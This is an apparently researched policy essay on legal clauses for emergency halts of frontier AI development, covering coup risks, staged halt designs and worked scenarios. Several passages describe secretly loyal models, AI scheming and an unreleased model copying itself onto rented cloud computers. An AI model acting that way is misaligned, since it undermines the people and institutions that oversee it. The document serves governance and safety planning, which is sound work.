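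Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Someone inside an AI project could give its models a *secret loyalty*, a hidden tendency to serve that person which tests fail to detect. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI far better than any human at hacking, persuasion, strategy or designing weapons, and use it to build up power until a coup is possible.

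An emergency takeover could give the minister exclusive access on its first day. If AI progressed ten times as fast as usual during a 60-day takeover, the minister would have systems the equivalent of 20 months ahead of those legislators use by the time they voted on renewal. The minister's staff could have used these systems to search opponents' computers for embarrassing secrets, or to work out which argument would win over each wavering member. Chan and colleagues, including Davidson, warn that checks between branches of government work only while nobody can vastly out-think and out-execute everyone else.

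A fixed term would protect even less against secret loyalties. If the minister's staff trained a model to be secretly loyal to the minister during those 60 days, and government departments went on using it, the minister would keep much of the benefit of the emergency powers after they expired.

A halt can also concentrate power if it exempts someone. Suppose a minister stops every laboratory but one, arguing that the country needs that one for defence, and legislators renew the 30-day halt five times, so it lasts about six months. If the exempt laboratory keeps working at five times today's pace, it will make as much progress in that time as it would in two and a half years at today's pace. It would then want the halt to continue, and so might a minister who had come to depend on its models. If the laboratory shared its best systems with the minister in return for the exemption, the minister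 would have most of the benefits of a takeover under a law that allowed only a halt.

### Reasons to doubt an AI-enabled seizure of power

No one has carried out a coup of this kind, and the argument depends on AI systems much more capable and more widely used than today's. Chan and colleagues give several reasons the effects might be milder. AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as hacking and mathematics long before it becomes superhuman generally, which would give other people time to respond. Experiments and supply chains would still take time. Some advances might also help defenders more than attackers.

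The strongest reply may be that other people would have good AI too, though this protects against a coup less well during an emergency than in ordinary times. If competitors and the public had models nearly as capable as the minister's, opponents could use them to check official claims, find surveillance software and protect their computers. But a fast takeoff makes small leads bigger. If progress were ten times faster than today, a three-month lead would equal two and a half years of progress at today's pace. A halt that bound everyone except the government would also stop the competitors who might have caught up.

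Other countries with advanced AI might prevent one government from dominating the world. They are less likely to protect that government's own citizens from permanent emergency rule, since many dictatorships have lasted for decades alongside stronger democracies. Rivals could make things worse, because a government can cite a foreign AI project as the reason the emergency must continue. Chan and colleagues also warn that a state which fears a rival's decisive lead might threaten or attack that rival first.

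The need for human cooperation is a more serious obstacle, at least for now. People have to guard data centres, repair power lines and arrest opposition leaders. A robot army would take years to build, even with excellent designs, and a government can't replace its civil service in 30 days. A sudden seizure of power is therefore unlikely within one short term of emergency powers, unless the government has already automated much of the army and administration. Chan and colleagues expect such automation to reduce the human support needed to seize power, but only in the longer run.

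In the next few years, the more likely danger seems to be an emergency like those in El Salvador or Hungary, where legislators voted for emergency powers and many citizens supported them. AI could help such a government watch its critics and win renewals of those powers, even if it didn't replace any soldiers. A coup would become more plausible the longer the emergency lasted, because the government would have more time to automate the state.

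### Repeated declarations and forgotten thresholds

Provisional self-declaration and automatic responses can both end in permanent rule, but they would get there differently.

| Route | Provisional self-declaration | Automatic response |
|---|---|---|
| Endless renewal | The minister declares again whenever an order expires | The threshold stays crossed, so nobody has to renew anything |
| Absorption into ordinary law | Legislators tire of repeated emergencies and make the power permanent | The threshold is in ordinary law from the start, and officials can quietly lower it |
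| Disabling the checks | The minister intimidates the reviewer or replaces its members | Whoever sets the threshold also controls the measurements |

Suppose a minister's orders last 45 days and the reviewer needs 44 days to reject one. Eight orders in a row, each rejected on day 44, would still cover 352 days. A ban on declaring a second emergency on the same evidence would not prevent this, because false alarms are common when the standard of proof is low, and the minister could wait for a new one. One remedy, suggested by France's 12-month limit, is to cap the number of days in any year that a minister may halt companies without confirmation, and to require advance approval once those days are used up.

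A captured reviewer would defeat that cap by confirming whatever the minister declared. The minister might capture it by appointing its members, cutting its budget or, as in Turkey, dismissing judges. Even reviewers under no pressure can accept claims of emergency for too long. American courts have upheld emergency exceptions to normal rulemaking years after the event that prompted them, according to *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025). Its example is a rule that let the aviation regulator suspend or revoke pilots' certificates.

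An automatic response gives the minister fewer chances to invent an emergency, but it can stay in force because nobody reviews it. Suppose a legislature bans training runs that use at least 100 times as much computing as a typical commercial project does today. If the typical project doubles in size every year, the ban will cover ordinary, harmless projects in less than seven years. Meanwhile, better methods could let someone build a dangerous model below the limit. Officials who enjoyed deciding on exemptions would have little reason to propose a new limit.

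Legislators could make the threshold itself expire, say after a year, unless they voted to keep or change it. A deadlocked legislature might then let it lapse just before it was needed. In that case, officials could still use the expired threshold, but only to order that models and logs be preserved and to send inspectors. These steps do little harm even if the threshold is outdated.

Self-declaration seems more dangerous than an automatic halt if the minister is dishonest and in a hurry, because it gives one person the whole power on the first day. But it requires a public act each time, which journalists can report and companies can challenge, whereas an automatic halt could become permanent without anyone having to defend it.

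### Powers that only stop things

A minister who can only stop AI work never gets sole use of the strongest model, which removes the most direct route to an AI-enabled coup. This limit also fits Bjørnskov and Voigt's finding that countries recover more slowly when the executive gains more from an emergency.

The limit does not prevent endless renewal, since a minister can renew a halt as easily as a takeover. It does not prevent favouritism either, so someone other than the minister would have to grant exemptions, publish them and give them a shorter term than the halt. Exemptions should be narrow, so that a company allowed to maintain hospital software, for example, cannot use its exemption to train a new model.

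The United States has not settled on this limit. The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September 2026 recommends controls and audits but does not address halting AI systems, according to Perez.

### A declarer with nothing to gain

Some evidence suggests that emergency powers tempt leaders to create crises that let them use those powers. *Emergency Powers in Democratic States and the Outbreak of Conflict* examines 147 constitutions and more than 500 amendments in democracies since 1816. Countries that expect wars may give their leaders stronger powers, so the thesis estimates the powers' effect using how specific a constitution is, which plausibly affects their strength without itself causing wars. It finds clear evidence that the powers give leaders an incentive to stir up international conflict. The method fails if countries with specific constitutions are more or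 less warlike for some other reason, but it handles reverse causation better than a simple correlation does.

For AI, the clause could bar anyone who runs a state AI project or owns shares in an AI company from declaring an emergency. That rule would be easy to write and would remove the most obvious conflicts of interest, but not political ones, because any minister might benefit from looking decisive or from hurting a company that funds the opposition.

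A career regulator serving a single fixed term would have less to gain from an emergency than an elected politician. But voters can't remove a regulator, and a government that wanted an emergency could try to appoint a loyal one. The regulator could be given only the power to start a short halt, and elected politicians could decide whether to extend it. A dishonest extension would then need help from people in both institutions.

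### Halts that bind the government

A halt that covers the government's own AI projects changes the minister's incentives more than any other safeguard does. Each extra day would delay those projects, so the minister would have a reason to end the halt as soon as it was safe. Including them would also prevent the government from gaining a lead while other developers were halted.

Defence officials would object that foreign rivals would keep working during a halt. The objection is reasonable, and would be strongest in a fast takeoff, when a month's delay matters most. A government might also hesitate to declare a halt in a real emergency if it would be bound by it too. The clause could let security agencies keep using existing models to protect networks but forbid them to train new ones or automate AI research. Officials would be tempted to call almost anything protection, so the verifier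 would need access to military data centres. Few governments would agree to that easily, but exempting classified projects would leave out the ones most useful for seizing power.

### Ending a halt when the work is done

Once a model has crossed a capability threshold, it stays above it, so the conditions for ending a halt should concern things people can still change. A clause might require the company to secure its model against theft, keep logs where its AI agents can't reach them, and pass an independent test of its shutdown procedure. The company could meet all of these conditions without making the model less capable.

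*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (2026), which compares emergency controls in blockchain software with those in constitutions, includes the principle that emergency measures should aim to combat the threat and restore ordinary functioning. It also notes the central worry that emergency powers may persist through repeated renewals or gradual changes in institutions.

A minister could prolong a halt by adding to the list of required safety measures whenever a company came close to completing it. The declaration should therefore set the list in advance. The verifier could remove an item that turned out to be unnecessary, but only the legislature could add one. Each item also has to be achievable. Requiring a company to "prove that the model is safe" would make the halt permanent, because nobody knows how to prove that.

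The work will sometimes take longer than expected, or a company may refuse to do it, but the halt still needs a final date. After that, legislators would have to pass an ordinary law to keep a particular model switched off. That law could have its own expiry date, though the French example shows how easily legislators can repeal such a date.

### Keeping the reviewers independent

Peltz found that abuse was less likely in countries with an independent high court and opposition parties able to investigate the government, and that the design of the emergency provisions also mattered. An AI clause could protect these institutions by forbidding the government to postpone elections, dismiss judges or amend the clause during an emergency. Turkey and Hungary both changed the rules during emergencies.

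Courts and legislators would also need AI systems that the minister does not control. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend sharing the most capable systems among several institutions, buying AI for critical government work from more than one supplier, and auditing models for secret loyalties. They also want AI projects to write rules against helping anyone seize power illegitimately and to build those rules into their models. Sharing models widely makes theft and misuse more likely, so it might be better to give courts and oversight committees supervised access without copies of the weights.

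These protections have to exist before the emergency. A minister who already controlled the strongest models and an automated police force could ignore a court order, and the court might have nobody left to enforce it.

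## Combined designs tested on hard cases

A clause can combine a fast response with an independent check by putting them in separate stages. A short halt at one laboratory starts automatically. A minister can extend it for a few weeks while others examine the evidence, but a longer halt requires a verifier to confirm the danger.

### A clause in three stages

The settings below are invented. They assume a testing institute that needs about ten days to reach a finding.

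| | Stage 1: automatic halt | Stage 2: declared halt | Stage 3: confirmed halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 3 days | Up to 21 days | 60 days, renewable |
| Who acts | The laboratory, without waiting for an order | The minister | The legislature |
| Evidence | Two separate readings that show an unusual jump | Those readings, or a signed alarm from someone with access to the laboratory | A finding by the testing institute |
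| Powers | Pause training and AI-run research at one laboratory, save models and logs, admit inspectors | Do the same at other named laboratories, and restrict models already in use | Continue the halt until laboratories finish a published list of safety work |
| Default | Work resumes on day 4 | Work resumes on day 25 | Work resumes on day 85 |

All these powers are stop-only, and they bind the government's own AI projects too.

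The hardest part of stage 1 is choosing its trigger. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that a trigger can reasonably fire before anyone is harmed if there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without intervention, and nobody can see both the risk and the harm it leads to. They model this on the World Health Organization's rule that a country must report any case of smallpox. An AI system that is rapidly improving its successors plausibly meets these conditions.

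Gomez and colleagues also warn that a condition that never goes away would leave a trigger permanently on. They suggest watching for an abnormal change instead, as banks do with fraud losses. Stage 1 could therefore start when AI systems do more than half of a laboratory's research and its models are improving five times as fast as in a reference year. The reference year has to stay fixed, because if officials updated it every month, a steady acceleration would always look normal.

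A narrow trigger will miss some dangers. When Gomez and colleagues ran ten incidents through their own criteria, the one involving strategic misalignment by an autonomous agent produced only an alert. The signed alarm in stage 2 can cover such cases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* proposes seven warning signs, including deception and "scheming", in which a model pursues its own goals while appearing to cooperate. A person has to judge whether a model is scheming, so these signs suit an inspector's alarm better than an automatic halt.

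The laboratory also has to be able to stop its AI systems. Perez examined 1,213 incidents of AI harm and found that nobody stopped the system in about 80% of them. When an AI agent could have been stopped but wasn't, people usually lacked the technical ability to stop it rather than the legal authority. Perez lists six places to interrupt an agent, from the model itself to the power supply, and stopping it at one may leave it running at another. For example, if the model stops responding, the program that directs the agent can still carry out the model's last instructions. Cutting the power may corrupt the logs that investigators need. A stage 1 plan should specify what to switch off and in what order, probably starting with the agents' access to outside tools and ending with the power.

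OpenAI did something like stage 1 voluntarily in August 2026. It could not rule out that Astra, a model in development, had reached the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. According to Perez, the company paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security controls and moved the model into isolated testing environments. OpenAI acted without proof, as an automatic rule would, but it chose which work to pause, and development continued.

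In stage 2, the minister can act on the readings or go straight to a declaration after a signed alarm. Going straight to a declaration starts the 21 days at once. A judge checks the papers within seven days. The institute starts work at the first alarm, so a ten-day check leaves two weeks for delays and a vote. The minister can choose milder measures than shutting down every model that customers use. The Kill Switch draft in the U.S. House of Representatives lists some for companies to prepare, such as slowing a model down, disabling one of its abilities or moving users to an earlier version, so a hospital could keep working with last year's model.

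Stage 3 needs an ordinary majority the first time, 60% for a renewal, and a rising majority after that. Laboratories could reopen in steps as they finish the safety work, much as Anthropic's models came back in June. If the halt lasted more than a few months, a ban on training would probably not be enough. *The Closing Window* predicts that governments would also have to restrict some AI research, because better methods keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous model needs.

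### A real jump with three weeks left

The following four thought experiments compare the staged clause with three simpler ones. Under pure verification, nobody can order a halt until the institute confirms the danger. Under pure self-declaration, the minister can halt every laboratory at once and renew the order every 30 days, and companies can sue. Under a pure automatic response, the stage 1 readings trigger a halt at every laboratory, which lasts until the readings return to normal. Halting the whole industry takes a week, but a single laboratory that has prepared for stage 1 can stop within a day.

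In this case the alarm is correct, and on day 1 three weeks remain before the point of no return.

| Design | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure verification | Institute starts checking | Still checking | Halted since day 17 | Halted if the institute has renewed its finding twice |
| Pure self-declaration | Minister orders a halt | Halt complete | Minister renews | Third order ends, with no independent finding |
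| Pure automatic response | Laboratories start to stop | Halt complete | Work has resumed | Too late, unless a second halt came quickly |
| Staged | One laboratory stops | Minister has extended the halt to others | Halted by a vote, after confirmation | Halted by a 60% vote, or reopening in steps |

Pure verification works only if nothing goes wrong. If the check took 15 days, about a third as long as the July investigation, the halt would be complete on day 22, with four days to spare.

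Self-declaration works if the minister acts by day 14. But people can hesitate even when the danger is obvious and a stop button is in front of them. Perez describes a man trapped at the bottom of an escalator near Boston in February 2026. Riders passed him for more than 20 minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. A minister deciding whether to halt an industry on uncertain evidence has much better reasons to hesitate than those riders had.

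The automatic halt starts in time, but it stops the laboratory's progress, so the pace reading returns to normal and work resumes with about two weeks left. A halt tied to a model's abilities would never end. The staged clause avoids both problems by using readings to start the halt and dates to end it.

### A faulty indicator

Now suppose there is no jump. One faulty computer handles both readings and inflates them.

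| Design | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure verification | Work continues while the institute checks | Work continues | Work continues, and the institute has found the fault | Work continues |
| Pure self-declaration | Minister orders a halt | Halt complete | Order expires | Work continues |
| Pure automatic response | Laboratories start to stop | Halt complete | Halted if engineers haven't repaired the indicator | Work continues, if the repair has held |
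| Staged | One laboratory stops | Work resumed on day 4 | Work continues | Work continues |

Pure verification is the best design here because it stops no laboratories. The staged clause stops one laboratory for three days. If there are 20 laboratories, a mistaken 30-day halt of the whole industry would lose up to 600 laboratory-days of work, the same as 200 false alarms at stage 1.

This assumes that the minister lets the first halt lapse. A nervous minister might extend it, and the industry would then lose about a week before the institute found the fault. Inspectors could prevent that by comparing the readings with the laboratory's own logs in the first three days. They would only have to find out whether the model or the instrument caused the alarm, not whether the model is harmless. Sending the two readings through separate computers would make this fault much less likely to trigger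 a halt.

### A laboratory that hides the jump

In the third case, the jump is real and three weeks remain, but the laboratory releases false figures. On day 5, one of its engineers tells the resident inspector that the figures are false.

| Design | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure verification | Nobody outside knows | Institute is negotiating access | Halt complete, nine days too late | Too late |
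| Pure self-declaration | Nobody outside knows | Laboratories are stopping | Halted | Halted if the minister has renewed twice |
| Pure automatic response | No alarm | No alarm | Too late | Too late |
| Staged | No alarm | Suspected laboratory has stopped and others are stopping | Halted by a vote, after confirmation | Halted by a 60% vote, or reopening in steps |

The verification row is based on access taking eight days to negotiate, as it did in July. Under the staged clause, inspectors can enter immediately and the laboratory has already stopped work, so it gains nothing by arguing over access.

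All four designs fail in the same way if the engineer keeps quiet, so protecting people who speak up may matter more than the choice of design. In a RAND report on AI systems that escape human control, Somani and colleagues recommend official channels for disclosure and legal protection for employees who use them.

Clearer reporting duties would also help. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have developers write a "national security case" for each frontier system before deploying it, then report within 24 hours any event that weakened a claim in it. An engineer would only need to know that a particular claim had become false, which is easier than deciding whether a model is dangerous. But a laboratory might never write such a case for a model it used only for its own research.

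### A minister who invents a jump before an election

An election is due on day 40. On day 1 the minister gets a friendly inspector to sign a false alarm, then declares an emergency.

| Design | Day 1 | Day 7 | Day 30 | Day 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pure verification | Institute starts checking | Still checking | No halt, and the institute has rejected the claim | No halt |
| Pure self-declaration | Minister orders a halt | Halt complete | Minister renews, so the vote takes place under an emergency | Companies may still be in court |
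| Pure automatic response | No halt, since the readings are normal | No halt | No halt | No halt |
| Staged | Laboratories start to stop | Judge is about to rule | Halt ended by day 10 | Companies claim compensation |

Here the staged clause does worse than two of the simpler designs, because it gives a dishonest minister more than a week. If the institute is late and the judge is too timid to refuse, the halt lasts 21 days but still lapses before the election.

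A more careful minister would declare the emergency five days before the election, so that people voted before either the judge or the institute had answered. The clause could cut the judge's deadline to two days during an election campaign, though the judge would then have very little time to study the evidence. The minister would mostly gain alarming headlines, since a power to pause AI research doesn't include a power to ban rallies or arrest opponents.

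Some cheats would beat the other designs too, such as capturing the institute or quietly lowering the automatic threshold the year before.

Pure verification is the better choice for anyone who thinks invented emergencies are much more likely than sudden jumps. The staged clause accepts some risk of abuse in return for a better chance of stopping a real jump in time. These cases are an easy test because the clause's settings fit their dates. Exercises in which people try to break the clause would be a harder test. RAND already runs "Day After AGI" exercises, in which participants act as senior US officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. RAND could give participants the staged clause and ask half of them to abuse it.

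### What published proposals supply

Existing laws on AI incidents deal with reporting, but "reporting is not response", as the policy organisation The Future Society says. No US federal plan covers what happens when a system crosses a dangerous threshold, though several recent proposals would supply parts of one.

Somani and colleagues mostly cover the work that has to come before stage 1. They want governments and developers to agree on what counts as losing control of an AI system and how to detect it. Developers would write rules for raising the alarm, rehearse them regularly and prepare quick, flexible containment measures. The main recommendations don't say which official could order a halt or how long it could last, so someone following them could notice a jump early and still have no legal way to stop it.

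The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, focuses on the stage 2 powers. In *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, Whittaker says the centre's September 2025 report found that the UK government lacks the powers to intervene in an AI crisis. The report recommends a law that lets the government demand information from AI companies, direct what they do and restrict access to their models. Whittaker's summary doesn't mention an independent check on these powers or an end date. The power to direct companies also looks wider than a power to stop them, and a drafter would need to narrow it.

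Mengesha, Collins and colleagues (2026) ask in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* what a government must be able to do in many different crises, without guessing which is most likely. In one example, an unreleased model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. A planner asks who would notice, which agency would be in charge and what legal powers it would need. Britain's pandemic planning shows the danger of relying on one forecast. Influenza topped the country's risk register from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not anticipate a disease that spread through people without symptoms.

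Mengesha and colleagues' early results apply to all three stages. They rated 13 of the 65 capabilities on their list and judged that a government could improvise only one of the 13 during a crisis. In some loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 were indispensable. The ratings came from the research team, at most two per capability, so the numbers are rough. The team says it set no triggers, so a government could use the method to learn that it needs inspectors, but not when to send them in.

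*Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), written for the think tank Chatham House, comes closest to the staged clause. It recommends emergency powers that start automatically under preset conditions. Governments could then demand data and impose temporary restrictions, subject to the courts and to strict transparency. National AI safety institutes would get formal roles in a crisis, which would make them natural verifiers. The recommendation does not specify the two settings that separate stage 1 from an open-ended emergency: how long the restrictions last, and whether they end if the institute finds nothing.

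These proposals give less detail on how a halt ends. China's emergency law at least has a separate phase for recovery and reconstruction, after prevention, monitoring and response. Zhang and colleagues report that Chinese guidelines from 2025 apply all four phases to generative AI and call for companies to assess their response after an emergency ends.

### Agreements drafted before a crisis

Wilkinson and colleagues doubt that countries will agree on binding AI rules in normal times. The United States has little reason to limit its own companies through a treaty, and China won't accept inspections that give outsiders access to its models' weights. A crisis might change their minds, but nobody can negotiate a treaty from scratch in a few weeks. Wilkinson and colleagues therefore suggest drafting agreements now and keeping them ready.

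Their precedent is the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which phases down hydrofluorocarbons, a group of industrial gases. The United States led the drafting of a text years before governments were willing to adopt it, which sped up the final agreement. Chatham House uses cases like this to derive three conditions for a useful draft. Countries have to settle the main obligations beforehand and be able to add or remove parts to suit the crisis. They should also rely on existing bodies to enforce the agreement, at least at first.

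An agreement that was drafted but not signed would still be too slow if only three weeks remained. For a fast takeoff, governments would have to sign it in advance and let it come into force when a stated event occurs, such as a stage 3 vote in one of the member countries. This is a bigger commitment than Kigali, because they would give up the chance to decide during the crisis. Their diplomats might agree more easily to something smaller, such as a promise to talk within 24 hours of any stage 1 halt.

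The agreement would also need a way to check that everyone was obeying it. *The Closing Window* describes a crude last resort in which each country switches off its AI chips and lets rivals' inspectors confirm that the chips have no power. Inspectors would not need to see any weights, which might answer China's objection. The shutdown would be enormously disruptive because customers would lose their AI services too, so it is more plausible for a few weeks than for a year. It also would not let anyone confirm that a country had deleted a dangerous model, because the weights are easy to copy.

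### Objections to staging

Critics could fairly call the clause complicated. Suppose a full response needs 12 capabilities, each with a 95% chance of working. If they fail independently, all 12 will work only 54% of the time. Simpler first steps are more likely to work. A three-day pause at one laboratory might need only four capabilities, which would all work about 81% of the time. Regular rehearsals would raise both figures, but the later stages would still be complicated, and a company with good lawyers could contest three sets of conditions.

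Gaps can open between one stage and the next. If the minister hesitates until day 5, the laboratory has two days to run whatever it had postponed. At eight times today's pace, that is 16 days' worth of progress. The clause could narrow this gap by letting the minister declare from the first hour and by keeping inspectors in the building after the halt lapses. Another gap could open on day 24 if the legislature hasn't voted. A law can require a vote by day 22, but it can't guarantee a majority. Extending the halt by a few days would reward a government that delayed the vote, so letting the halt lapse is safer, even though this will sometimes end a justified one.

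Repeated automatic halts could also add up to a long halt that nobody had approved. A limit of two automatic halts a year at each laboratory would prevent that, and the minister would have to decide on any further halt.

Foreign rivals would keep working while a laboratory was halted. Stages 1 and 2 last 24 days, so a rival at today's pace would gain 24 days. If AI had already made the rival five times faster, it would gain four months' worth of today's progress in those stages, and 14 months' worth by the end of stage 3. A country with a comfortable lead can go through the first two stages without any agreement, but it can't safely go through the third without one. This is the best reason to draft an agreement early.

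A country might break an agreement. Scher and colleagues concede that while large stocks of AI chips exist, a state could build a superintelligence before others had time to stop it. Dismantling the chips might give other countries a decade or more of warning. Scher and colleagues prefer to keep the chips and hope that inspections and the will to enforce the rules would be enough. No one has shown that these would be enough during a fast takeoff.

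Finally, people may treat the first halt as proof of danger. The laboratory's share price will have fallen, and officials may say that the system would not have stopped the work without good reason. Ministers will also have an incentive to extend the halt, because they can then claim to have been careful, whereas they will take the blame if they let it lapse and something goes wrong.

The staged clause reduces this pressure slightly because no official chose to start the first halt, so no official's reputation depends on it being right. The law could also bar the judge and the institute from counting the halt itself as evidence, and require the government to publish how many earlier alarms were false.

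Governments could go further and stop each laboratory for a few hours every year as a drill. Drills would show whether the off switch worked and would make a real halt look less like a judgment against the laboratory. But, as with fire alarms, staff who have been through many drills may be slow to react to a real halt.
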